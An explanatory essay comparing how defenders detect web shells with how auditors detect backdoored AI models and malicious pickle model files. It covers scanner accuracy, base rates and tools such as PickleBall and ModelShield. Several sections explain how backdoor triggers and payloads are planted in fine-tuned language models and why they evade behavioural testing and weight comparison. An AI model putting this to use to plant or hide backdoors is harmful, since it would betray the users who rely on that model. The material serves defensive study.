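# Signature scanning, behavioural testing and the detection of backdoored AI models

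## Web shells, backdoored models and the ways of checking them

A web shell is a malicious file or code fragment on a web server that lets an attacker run commands through web requests. Security software can recognise a known web shell by its signature, which is a stored hash, string or pattern that identifies the malicious file or its traffic. A small edit to the file is often enough to prevent a match. An AI model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted to appear only under a chosen condition. Anyone who downloads a model from a stranger has reason to look for one. Since a small edit can hide a web shell from a scanner, an auditor (here, anyone who checks a model before relying on it) needs to know which checks to trust for a trained model.

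A web shell is much easier to read than a trained model. Attackers often write web shells in ordinary web languages such as PHP or ASP, according to Microsoft's *Ghost in the shell* (2020), so a patient programmer can open the file and work out what it does. MITRE ATT&CK's *Server Software Component* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists dozens of groups and campaigns that have used the technique, including the 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers. Reading the code may not settle whether a web shell is malicious, because some administrators use web shells as legitimate management tools, according to *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Australian Signals Directorate.

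### Weights, triggers and payloads

A language model consists mostly of matrices of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, many developers start from someone else's checkpoint, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the change was for.

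Suppose a museum hires a contractor to fine-tune a small model that answers visitors' questions. The model gives the right opening hours and ticket prices, and decent directions to the café. But the contractor has planted a backdoor that makes the model falsely reply that the museum is closed today whenever a question contains the words "marble umbrella". That phrase is the trigger. A trigger can be any word, phrase, topic or circumstance that activates a backdoor. The false reply is the payload, the part of the attack that does the harm.

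Researchers plant backdoors about as innocuous as this one to study them. The experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used eight, each with three random words as its trigger. One switched the model's output into French, and another switched it into capital letters. Attackers have a wider choice of triggers and payloads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers that are not fixed strings, such as the topic of a prompt or a mention of events later than the model's training data, and payloads such as complying with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse.

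Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a formal definition. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *T* for the trigger. A backdoored model then follows a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if *x* contains *T*, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The auditor's problem is that the museum's model behaves like an honest model on every question that lacks the phrase, because it draws those answers from the baseline distribution.

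Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoored behaviour. If 194 of 200 questions containing "marble umbrella" get a reply announcing a closure, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, say 176 out of 200, or 88%. In the experiments in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), working backdoors had an attack success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%, as it was without them. A backdoor that spoiled the ordinary answers would be noticed. The contractor knows the trigger phrase and can compute both figures, but the museum can compute only clean accuracy, which looks normal.

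### Code in the files, behaviour in the weights

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft explains in a February 2026 post on backdoor detection. A check for one kind of tampering in a downloaded model may not detect the other.

An attacker who tampers with the code hides conventional malware in the model's files or metadata, and it runs on the victim's computer as soon as someone loads the model. This threat is closely related to the web shell, and Microsoft treats ordinary malware scanning as the first line of defence against it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security firm Protect AI had examined more than four million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3% of the models. Not every such issue is an attack, and the count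 doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights.

Tampering with a model's weights leaves no malicious code to find, because the harmful behaviour is learned. The museum's model runs on the same software as an untampered one, so a malware scan of its folder would come back clean. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction when discussing defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They write that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models call for new approaches.

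An attacker can also alter the model's architecture, the published plan of how its layers connect, though this is a borderline case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, sets it aside and concentrates on weights, because a buyer can compare the plan with well-known designs and ask the seller to justify any departure. In one attack the report considers, someone downloads an open model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name, which requires no break-in. As Bullwinkel and colleagues observe, the cost of training encourages people to share and reuse models, so one compromised checkpoint can reach many users.

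### Four kinds of check

**Signature scanning** looks for matches with known web shells or backdoored models. The NSA considers it unreliable for web shells, which are easy to modify, though it still finds popular ones that attackers reuse almost unchanged. For models, a list of hashes of known backdoored checkpoints would identify only exact copies of them.

**Known-good comparison** means checking a file or model against a trusted copy and examining every difference. For web shells the NSA calls this the best method, and it is easy to see why: most files in a web application should be identical to the vendor's, so an administrator has only a short list of discrepancies to review. With a model, much depends on what the supplier says it is. If the download is supposed to be an unaltered copy of a published checkpoint, comparing hashes settles the question, since any difference at all is grounds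 for rejecting it. If it is supposed to be a fine-tune, differences are exactly what the auditor should expect. The auditor can still subtract the weights of a reference model, a trusted checkpoint that is usually the base model, from those of the suspect:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

This shows exactly how fine-tuning changed each matrix. Most of the change, as Khilar notes, concerns the ordinary task. In the museum's case, that means opening hours and ticket prices, and the umbrella is somewhere in the rest. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight comparisons ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high ranking there shows that a model learned to recognise the trigger, but not that it has a backdoor.

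**Static analysis for anomalies** also examines a suspect file or model without running it, but it looks for features that are unusual in themselves, with or without a trusted copy to compare. The TrojAI teams computed statistics of the weights, from simple means and norms to measures of their spectral structure, and trained classifiers to separate clean models from backdoored ones. These methods need examples to establish what is usual. Some require a large collection of models labelled clean or backdoored. Khilar's method, which combines this kind of check with a known-good comparison, requires the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it (five are enough).

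**Behavioural testing** means running the program or model and judging what it does. It can work well on a web server, because a web shell in use makes the server behave oddly. To orient themselves, for example, attackers commonly use a web shell to launch the Windows utility that displays network settings, which few benign web servers do. The attacker supplies the input that causes this behaviour, but someone testing a model before deployment has to supply the input that triggers the backdoor without knowing what it is. Khilar puts the vocabulary of a small model at about fifty thousand tokens, the words and word-pieces it reads. That makes about 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, which an auditor would need some four thousand years to try at a thousand per second.

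The access that each check requires often decides the matter before its accuracy comes into question.

| Kind of check | Access to the suspect | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against known-bad items | The file | A list of signatures |
| Known-good comparison | The file or the weights | A trusted copy or reference model |
| Static analysis for anomalies | The file or the weights | Examples of clean items, sometimes of bad ones too |
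| Behavioural testing | Queries | Inputs that might contain the trigger |

A company that rents a model over the internet can use only the check in the last row. Someone who downloads the weights can in principle use all four, and can also record the model's internal activity while it runs, as Microsoft's scanner does. Even then, there may be no trusted copy to compare the model with. A model trained from scratch has no base model to subtract, and Reese and colleagues trained their test models that way whenever they could, partly because it made detection harder for methods that rely on comparison.

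### What a detector's score means

A false positive is a clean file or model that a check wrongly flags. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were "a major issue" throughout TrojAI. One reason is that a badly trained model can look like a sabotaged one. If a network keeps mistaking one kind of road sign for another, the cause may be a backdoor or just poor training.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one clean model. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models flagged, across all possible thresholds. The area under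 the curve, the ROC-AUC, summarises it in one number, which is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. In this example, the detector ranks 11 of the 12 possible pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0.

TrojAI eventually adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure because its earlier metric penalised detectors for badly calibrated probabilities even when they sorted the models correctly. But ROC-AUC does not account for how rare backdoors are. Adding a thousand copies of each clean model to the example would leave the ROC-AUC at 0.92, but the threshold of 0.35 would then produce three true alarms and more than a thousand false ones.

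Rarity matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Run it on 100,000 models:

- 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,089 flagged models, 90 have backdoors, which is about 8%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are genuine (the precision) is

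d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is assumed for this example, and the result depends heavily on it. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built contained backdoors. At that base rate, 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore perform very well on a balanced test set and still produce mostly false alarms on a public repository where backdoors are rare.

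Security researchers have long known about this effect. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a recent example from software that watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken them over. One detector had a seemingly respectable ROC-AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of the cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at the threshold the researchers had set.

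Reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching the last few backdoors. If the scanner in the example caught every backdoor, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%, but if it flagged 0.1% of clean models instead of 1%, its precision would rise to 47%. Commercial antivirus products have achieved much lower false positive rates than 0.1% on ordinary files. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) cites tests with fewer than 20 false positives in over a million files, although the details of the test set are not public. A model scanner with that false positive rate would flag about two clean models in the batch of 100,000.

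Even at 8% precision, the scanner is still useful. It narrows 100,000 models to 1,089, and a flagged model is about eighty times more likely to have a backdoor than one picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check each flagged model. If each check takes an expert a week, nobody will do a thousand of them. A scanner that also proposes a candidate trigger is much more useful, because the auditor can type it in and see what the model does. Khilar estimates that confirming a backdoor takes minutes if the auditor starts with one correct token of the trigger phrase.

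## Why signatures miss a modified web shell, and what finds it

A web shell's signature can be a hash of the whole file, a few strings from it, or a compact summary that similar files share. These types of signature tolerate different amounts of change, as a few edits to a harmless text file will show.

### Hashes, patterns and similarity scores

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash of a text file containing only "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added at the end, the hash begins ef537f25. You can't tell from the two hashes that the files differ by only one character. Matching by exact hash therefore misses a file after any change, but it gives practically no false positives, because the chance that two different files share a SHA-256 hash is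 about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

A string pattern still matches after any change outside the string. A scanner that searches for "brown fox" still finds it in "the quick brown fox" after someone adds a full stop, but not after someone misspells "brown" as "brawn". A looser pattern, "quick" followed by any word and then "fox", matches despite the misspelling, but it also matches a harmless file about a quick red fox. Many rules require several strings, or a minimum number from a longer list. A rule that requires any three of five strings still matches after an edit changes two of them.

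Similarity hashes give similar files similar numbers. One of them, Simhash, takes four steps:

1. Split the file into features, such as its words.
2. Hash each feature to 64 bits.
3. For each of the 64 positions, add one for every feature that has a 1 there and subtract one for every feature that has a 0.
4. Record a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

Every feature has a small influence on every bit, so changing a few features overturns few of the totals. If θ is the angle between the two files' feature counts, treated as vectors, the expected number of differing bits is about

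64 · θ / π.

If one word is misspelled in an essay of 1,000 different words, the cosine of the angle is 999/1,000, so θ is about 0.045 radians and on average about one bit changes. An essay with no words in common would differ in about 32 bits, as two random numbers would. A scanner that accepts up to three differing bits tolerates roughly eleven changed words in the thousand. Fuzzy hashing, another common design, cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, so a local edit changes only the hashes of the pieces it touches. Both designs need a threshold, and a looser one matches more unrelated files.

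Similarity can also mislead defenders who use it to identify harmless files. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distilling Benign Knowledge with Fine-Grained AST Fragments* that such methods can overgeneralise and classify malicious files as harmless. A long legitimate file is still very similar to the original after an attacker adds a little hostile code.

Many real web shells differ only superficially. In *No Honor Among Thieves*, Starov, Dahse and colleagues (2016) gathered 1,396 files that appeared to be PHP web shells from hacking sites and researchers' decoy servers. When they ignored comments, spacing and the names of variables and functions, only 804 distinct shells remained. A list of exact hashes could need a separate entry for each of the other 592 files, although they added almost nothing new.

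### How much signatures catch

The NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate distrust signatures on the host (the server itself) because web shells are easy to modify and attackers often obfuscate them, rewriting the code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. Signatures for network traffic have similar weaknesses, since attackers often encrypt or disguise the messages they exchange with a shell and can change the fixed values that a traffic signature relies on.

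The agencies name five popular shells, including China Chopper and C99, that signatures may still catch because attackers reuse them. Once an investigator has found one shell, a signature of its traffic can also help find other servers infected with it. Reuse seems to be common. Alert Logic, a security company, examined more than 3,000 attempts to upload web shells and found only 33 distinct shells, two of which may have been new to its analysts.

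On 30 September 2026, someone in Brazil uploaded an archive containing two malicious files to VirusTotal, an online service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Most of the engines recognised the first as Ebury, a known backdoor program. None flagged the second, which Alex.Turing and Acey9 (2026), in *CWPdoor*, identified as a modified copy of the web server that runs Control Web Panel, a tool for managing Linux servers. In CWPdoor, the attacker added the hostile code to the server program itself, whereas an ordinary web shell is a script left among the website's files.

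A single attack campaign can require many signatures. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint in July 2025 to upload a small web shell that read the server's cryptographic keys and returned them on request. The attackers gave the file several slightly different names. The report lists hashes that defenders can search for, including three for web shells with identical descriptions and twelve for variants of one backdoor that plugs into the web server. Renaming a file does not change the hash of its contents, so a hash search would find an exact copy under any name. Any change to the contents requires a new entry, which someone can add only after obtaining the new variant.

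Measured detection rates are mixed. A decade ago, Starov and colleagues submitted 481 shells to VirusTotal, which then used 56 engines. Ninety percent of the shells were flagged by at least one engine, but the best single engine caught only 72.5% and the second best 67.2%. Gao and colleagues ran six detectors on 50,063 malicious PHP files, mostly from a cloud company, and 132,333 harmless ones from public software such as WordPress.

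| Detector | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | General antivirus | 5% | under 0.01% |
| PHP-malware-scanner | Text patterns | 35% | 0.21% |
| CloudWalker | Static and dynamic analysis | 41% | 0.67% |
| PHP-malware-finder | Decodes obfuscated code, then matches patterns | 69% | 0.89% |
| BackdoorMan | Decodes obfuscated code, then looks for malicious operations | 94% | 9.5% |
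| ShellSweep | Measures how random the text looks | 97% | 97% |

No detector in the table catches more than 70% of the malicious files while flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. ShellSweep flags nearly everything, so its alarms don't help separate malicious files from harmless ones. The researchers suspect that its default threshold is too low. They report that the industry will not accept more than one false positive in ten thousand files. Only ClamAV meets that standard, probably because it concentrates on other kinds of malware. The standard is strict because scanners have to check so many files. The cloud service the researchers studied receives about 100 million new PHP files a day, and PHP-malware-scanner would raise more than 200,000 false alarms daily if its false positive rate were the same there.

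### What the NSA recommends instead

The NSA's first choice is known-good comparison, which takes only a short script. The script computes the hash of every file in the live web application and in a trusted copy, then lists the files whose hashes appear only in the live one. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, which makes an exact hash a poor signature but is useful here because it puts any altered file on the list. The defender doesn't need to have seen the shell before. Earlier guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Web Shells* (2015), advises administrators to keep the trusted copy offline, where an intruder on the server cannot alter it.

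The false positives are legitimate changes, such as a local customisation or an update that nobody applied to the trusted copy. Someone has to review each one, and a file's date is poor evidence that a change is legitimate. The NSA warns that attackers alter timestamps to make a shell look like part of a routine update. In September 2026 the security firm Huntress found an attacker on servers belonging to a shared recreation-booking platform. On one of them, according to IntelFusions' *Attacker signs up, then backdoors parks and rec servers* (2026), the attacker had renamed five web shells to resemble ordinary site files and changed their dates to match. Comparing hashes with a trusted copy would expose such files, because a file's name and date do not affect its hash.

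Comparison works only on the files it covers. The NSA notes that some web shells run entirely in memory and leave no file to compare. CWPdoor does leave a file, and the attacker's changes gave it a different hash from the genuine server program. But that program sits outside the website's folder, so an administrator who compared only the web application would miss it. The script that installed CWPdoor also restored the original timestamps.

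Where software changes constantly, reviewing every difference by hand is out of the question. Gao and colleagues developed a version of known-good comparison for this situation, called ASTBAR. It breaks harmless programs into small structural fragments and stores them in a base *B*. For a new file with the set of fragments *T*, it computes

similarity = |B ∩ T| / |T|

and clears the file only if the result is exactly 1, meaning that every fragment has already appeared in harmless software. An update that rearranges familiar code can pass, but one unfamiliar fragment is enough to withhold clearance. In the laboratory, the strict version of ASTBAR nearly halved ShellSweep's false positives, from 103,416 to 53,313, without losing a single correct detection. On the cloud service it cleared about 97.6% of the new PHP files each day and removed some 700 false alarms, which the researchers value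 at 30 hours of expert work.

Over ten weeks, two experts examined the files on which ASTBAR and the antivirus engines disagreed, and found that the engines were wrong every time. This is good evidence about the disagreements, but the experts would not have seen a malicious file that both ASTBAR and the engines missed. ASTBAR also clears 97.6% of 100 million files a day, which leaves about 2.4 million for the engines to check.

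The NSA next recommends looking for anomalies in web traffic. Each request to a web server normally includes a user agent string, which identifies the visitor's browser. An ordinary page attracts visitors with many browsers and IP addresses, whereas usually only the attacker visits a web shell. One of the agency's queries lists pages requested by at most five kinds of browser or at most five IP addresses. Another lists requests that do not name the page the visitor came from. The method works best against attackers who are new to a network and don't yet know what its usual visitors look like.

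These searches produce many false positives. A little-used staff page may have as few visitors as a web shell, and some applications generate a new URL for every request. One of the NSA's scripts lists the 5% of pages with the least varied visitors, so on a site with 2,000 pages it lists 100 even if the server is clean. The agency considers some other signs even weaker, including unusually large responses and visits at odd hours. It expects them to flag many benign pages and recommends using them only where normal traffic is uniform.

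Unusual child processes (programs that the web server launches) are a more direct sign. The NSA lists forty Windows programs and twelve Linux programs that attackers often run through web shells and that harmless applications rarely start. Microsoft's advice on the SharePoint attacks included a search that doesn't depend on the exact contents of the web shell. It checks whether the web server process has launched a command window with encoded instructions.

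Many web applications launch other programs for legitimate reasons, so the NSA tells administrators to check whether the application is meant to use each program the search reports. The Linux list includes everyday commands for listing a folder and printing a file, which a harmless script might well use. The NSA gives no false positive rates for any of its methods, and the rates surely vary between servers.

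Child-process evidence can greatly narrow a search, as an example from October 2026 shows. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) covers attempts to exploit two newly disclosed flaws in PHP. In the first week, GreyNoise's decoy servers and other sensors recorded 209,276 attempts. Only two had succeeded, and GreyNoise identified them because the web server had started a command shell. Recognising the attempts alone would have left an analyst with more than 200,000 events. This evidence is easier to interpret on a decoy than on a working server, where a real application might start a command shell for legitimate reasons.

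File integrity monitoring software monitors a website's folders and either reports changes as they happen or blocks them. The NSA classes it as prevention and suggests it for administrators who cannot stop the web application from writing to those folders. It can also block only some changes, such as any upload that isn't a PDF when the application handles only PDFs. A rule like that should have stopped the intruder on the recreation platform, who registered as a member and uploaded web shells through its document feature.

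Routine maintenance sets off the monitor because it cannot distinguish an update from a web shell. The NSA advises administrators to start by recording changes without blocking them, to make exceptions where the application needs to write files, and to turn the rules off during updates if necessary. An attacker may also be able to write files wherever an exception applies.

### The antivirus lesson in four premises

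The case for watching behaviour instead of matching signatures rests on four premises:

1. Signatures match a file's form.
2. An attacker can change the form cheaply while keeping the function.
3. The harmful function must show itself in behaviour.
4. The defender can observe that behaviour.

If all four are true, a defender who watches the right behaviour can catch a web shell that matches no signature.

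There is good experimental evidence that signatures match form. Starov and colleagues used a decoding service to strip the obfuscation from their 481 shells and submitted them to VirusTotal again. The decoded shells behaved the same, yet the average number of engines that flagged each one fell from 15 to 10. The researchers conclude that some engines had most likely stored pieces of the obfuscated text without decoding it. Some engines may also have treated the obfuscation itself as suspicious, which is also a test of form.

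Attackers can change a web shell's form with little effort, as the twelve hashes for a single SharePoint backdoor suggest, although many do not bother. Even when they do, a static check can cover more than form, because a programmer can read a web shell's code. Language models can now do some of this reading. *Can LLMs Handle WebShell Detection?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 found 86% of the web shells in its tests, and its alarms were very rarely wrong. With a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B, only 39% of the alarms were correct. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. The argument for behavioural detection is therefore weaker when the defender can read the code than it is for a trained model, whose weights nobody can read in this way.

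A web shell that never does anything does no harm, so its harmful function must, almost by definition, appear in its behaviour, but defenders have to know where to look. Starov and colleagues found a feature for running system commands in 59% of their shells, a file browser in 67% and a database browser in about half. A system command usually starts a child process, but PHP can read files and query databases inside the web server without starting one. A defender who monitors only child processes could therefore miss an intruder copying a customer database, although records of database queries or outgoing traffic might reveal the theft.

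The attacker chooses when to use the web shell and which commands to run, but has to run them on the victim's own server, where the defender can usually observe and record the behaviour. IntelFusions reports that Huntress's staff removed the web shells from another of the recreation platform's servers after the intruder had run only a handful of commands.

This advantage has limits. CWPdoor keeps the attacker's requests out of the server's access log, so an administrator who relied on that log would miss them. But Alex.Turing and Acey9 found that the backdoor passes commands to a helper process through a named channel, and an administrator can look for both the process and the channel. An intruder with enough control can also attack the monitoring. One of the groups behind the SharePoint attacks switched off some protections in Microsoft's antivirus software. Records are much harder to tamper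 with afterwards if the server sends them to another machine as events happen.

Observation may also come too late. The SharePoint web shell returned the server's keys in response to a single request, so removing it after its first use would not have undone the theft. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace their keys as well as install the security update. Behavioural detection on a server normally begins when the attack does, so it can limit the damage from a web shell but cannot establish beforehand that a file is safe.

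### Programs that stay dormant in a test

A defender can run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and see what it does. This behavioural test requires the defender to supply the input that an attacker would supply on a live server. If the program waits for a password, a particular visitor or a certain date, the test may end before it does anything harmful.

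Web shells commonly have such conditions. Of the 481 shells that Starov and colleagues analysed, 250 contained some form of authentication, though it was switched on by default in only 71. The code in 76 of the shells checked the visitor's browser identification against a blacklist, mostly to hide from search engines. Google's crawler would receive an ordinary "page not found" message from 61 of the shells. Eleven gave that message to everyone who did not log in, so an automated test that loaded the page without logging in would miss them.

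The researchers had to deal with dormancy when they tested whether web shells secretly report their location to third parties. They installed 541 shells on a server and visited each one three times a day for eight weeks with an automated browser. If a shell asked for a password, they first edited its code to remove the check. When loaded, 29% of the shells made the browser contact outside domains, although some of that traffic was accidental, such as a request to an advertising service. The researchers assumed that any reporting code would run as soon as the main page loaded, so they would have missed code that ran only after the user clicked on something.

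Observers interpreted the same web shell differently in a campaign in early 2026. Attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti EPMM, a product that organisations use to manage mobile phones. On 9 February the security company Defused described a dormant implant on compromised servers. According to Help Net Security's *Ivanti EPMM exploitation*, the implant activated only when a web request contained a specific parameter, and Defused had not seen anyone use it. Defused and others called these implants "sleeper" shells, and one suspicion was that a broker had planted them to sell access later. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, saw dormant backdoors in the campaign as a way to keep access after the victim had installed the patch.

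NVISO's *Ivanti EPMM ‘Sleeper Shells’ not so sleepy?* (2026) found more activity in the logs of a real victim's server between 3 and 11 February. About 140 requests to the suspicious page ran no commands, as Defused had described, but close to 30 others did carry commands. These came in seven blocks of four, each of which tried to copy a database, archive two sets of files and then delete the evidence. NVISO cannot be sure that one attacker sent both kinds of request, but considers it unlikely that two unrelated groups were using the same file and parameter on the same server at the same time. The logs had recorded the input someone used to activate the shell, so the investigators did not have to guess it.

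Guessing would not work on CWPdoor, because it acts only on a request with a valid digital signature, which nobody can practically produce without the attacker's private key. It handles every other request as a normal web server would, so a tester could send it millions of requests and see only correct replies. Alex.Turing and Acey9 discovered what it does by reverse-engineering the program, helped by function names the attacker had left in it.

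Researchers have built tools that don't need the right input. In a review of the field, *Enhancing Webshell Detection With Deep Learning-Powered Methods* (2024) describes Cubismo, which forces a PHP script down all its possible paths, including those that would normally run only after a correct password. Cubismo passes the concealed code it uncovers to ordinary malware scanners and treats the script as a web shell if they flag any of it. No such tool can be infallible, since theorists have proved that perfect malware detection is impossible, but it can reveal much that a simple test run would miss.

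Sandboxes also raise false alarms. On the cloud service that Gao and colleagues studied, the sandbox engine produced 54% of all false positives, and the engine that matched fixed rules produced 0.01%. These shares depend partly on how many files each engine judged, so they are not error rates. In one case, the sandbox flagged a script that used a risky technique for loading files. The script was harmless because it always loaded the same file, and no visitor could change that. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work on anomaly detection in which a detector caught 98.5% of malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless files. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.17% cut the detection rate to 37.8%.

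A tool can force a program down every path because the program's author wrote those paths into the code. A password-protected web shell, for example, contains an instruction that compares the visitor's password with the right one, and the tool can find and override it. The museum's model has no separate instruction that checks for "marble umbrella". Its response to the phrase comes from the same weights that produce its answers about tickets and opening hours, so there is no branch for the tool to force.

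## Checking the files and code that come with a model

The museum's model has no code branches that a tool could force to run, but the folder it comes in may contain ordinary code with such branches. Anyone who shares a model has to save its weights in a file, and some file formats store instructions along with the numbers.

### Model files that run code

Saving a model converts its objects in memory into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. Python, the main language for working with models, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Most of the instructions do simple things, such as making a number, making a list, or appending the number to the list. But a model also contains types of object defined by libraries, which pickle has no built-in way to make. Pickle therefore has an instruction that imports a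 Python function by name and another that calls the function with arguments from the file.

These two instructions let whoever writes the file choose which functions run on the computer of whoever opens it. A harmless file names a function that arranges numbers into a matrix, but a malicious one can name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run before the user has asked the model anything. The Python documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and tells users to open only data they trust. Even so, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, the leading library for developing models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

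Newer models seem to use pickle less. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and met a similar popularity threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes old repositories and relies on file extensions. Pickle is also still used, and the most popular pickle file in the newer sample had 7.2 million downloads a month.

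### What file scanners catch

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions the file would import. Protect AI's ModelScan compares those names with a denylist of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines a denylist with a list of safe functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that can block every import not on an allowlist.

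A denylist has the same weakness as a list of web shell signatures, because it misses any dangerous function that nobody has added. An allowlist avoids this gap, but it rejects harmless models that need an unlisted function. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, uses an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219, about 15%, contained a model that the unpickler could not load. The developers of one language-processing library had turned the protection off so that their models would work.

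The name of a function in a file may not show whether the file is malicious. Python's getattr function, which fetches a named part of an object, is needed to rebuild many image-recognition models in the YOLO family, but an attacker can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face's scan had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr legitimately.

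Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to write a separate allowlist for each type of model. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model, in four steps:

1. Start with the class that defines the model, which is the library's template for that type of object.
2. If a class names a special function for rebuilding its objects, permit that function and put the types of its arguments in a queue for analysis.
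3. Otherwise, permit the class itself and queue its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. Take the next class from the queue and repeat until none remain.

PickleBall then replaces the normal pickle loader with one that refuses to call any function the analysis did not permit. If the file imports an unlisted function, the new loader substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses it. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the new loader added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

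The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 popular benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious models. It blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the benign ones, or 79.8%, while the weights-only unpickler loaded 157. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from one text-processing library but only 15 of 51 from the latest YOLO library, mainly because those files used inconsistent names for the same functions.

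In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran more tools, including their own, ModelShield, on the same 336 models. The table combines results from the two studies.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Benign models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Separate allowlist for each type of model | 84 | 51 |
| Weights-only unpickler | One short allowlist | 84 | 95 |
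| ModelAudit | Denylist and patterns of known vulnerabilities | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and list of safe functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of actions | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and looks for a few suspicious actions | 44 | 0 |

Ali and Case also tried Fickling, which flagged every benign model and caught only two malicious ones, partly because it could not read PyTorch's archives.

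The malicious models in this test probably make the static scanners look better than they are. Of the 84 models, 82 came from earlier scanning studies, so the set leaves out whatever the scanners used in those studies had missed. Many of the payloads also do little. Ali and Case found that 16 of them only print a message, and that one supposedly malicious file contains no payload.

ModelShield tests a model's behaviour by loading it in an isolated process, giving it an invented input and recording its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. It compares these calls with 195 attack patterns, such as reading a private key and sending it to another computer. Of the 37 malicious models it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked, four had broken payloads, and one was the mislabelled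 file. An auditor might still want to know about a harmless file, such as one that prints "hacked", because its author could have run something worse.

Behavioural testing works better on these files than on a dormant web shell because loading the model is usually enough to trigger the malicious code, and any tester can do that. Some of this code runs only on a particular input, however, and the input ModelShield invents may not trigger it.

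Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in the spring of 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 they scanned from Hugging Face. They describe two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer and had been available for three days and downloaded 108 times when they found it. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 and ModelScan 29%. ModelShield's detection rate is unknown because the 41 include only the malicious models that it found.

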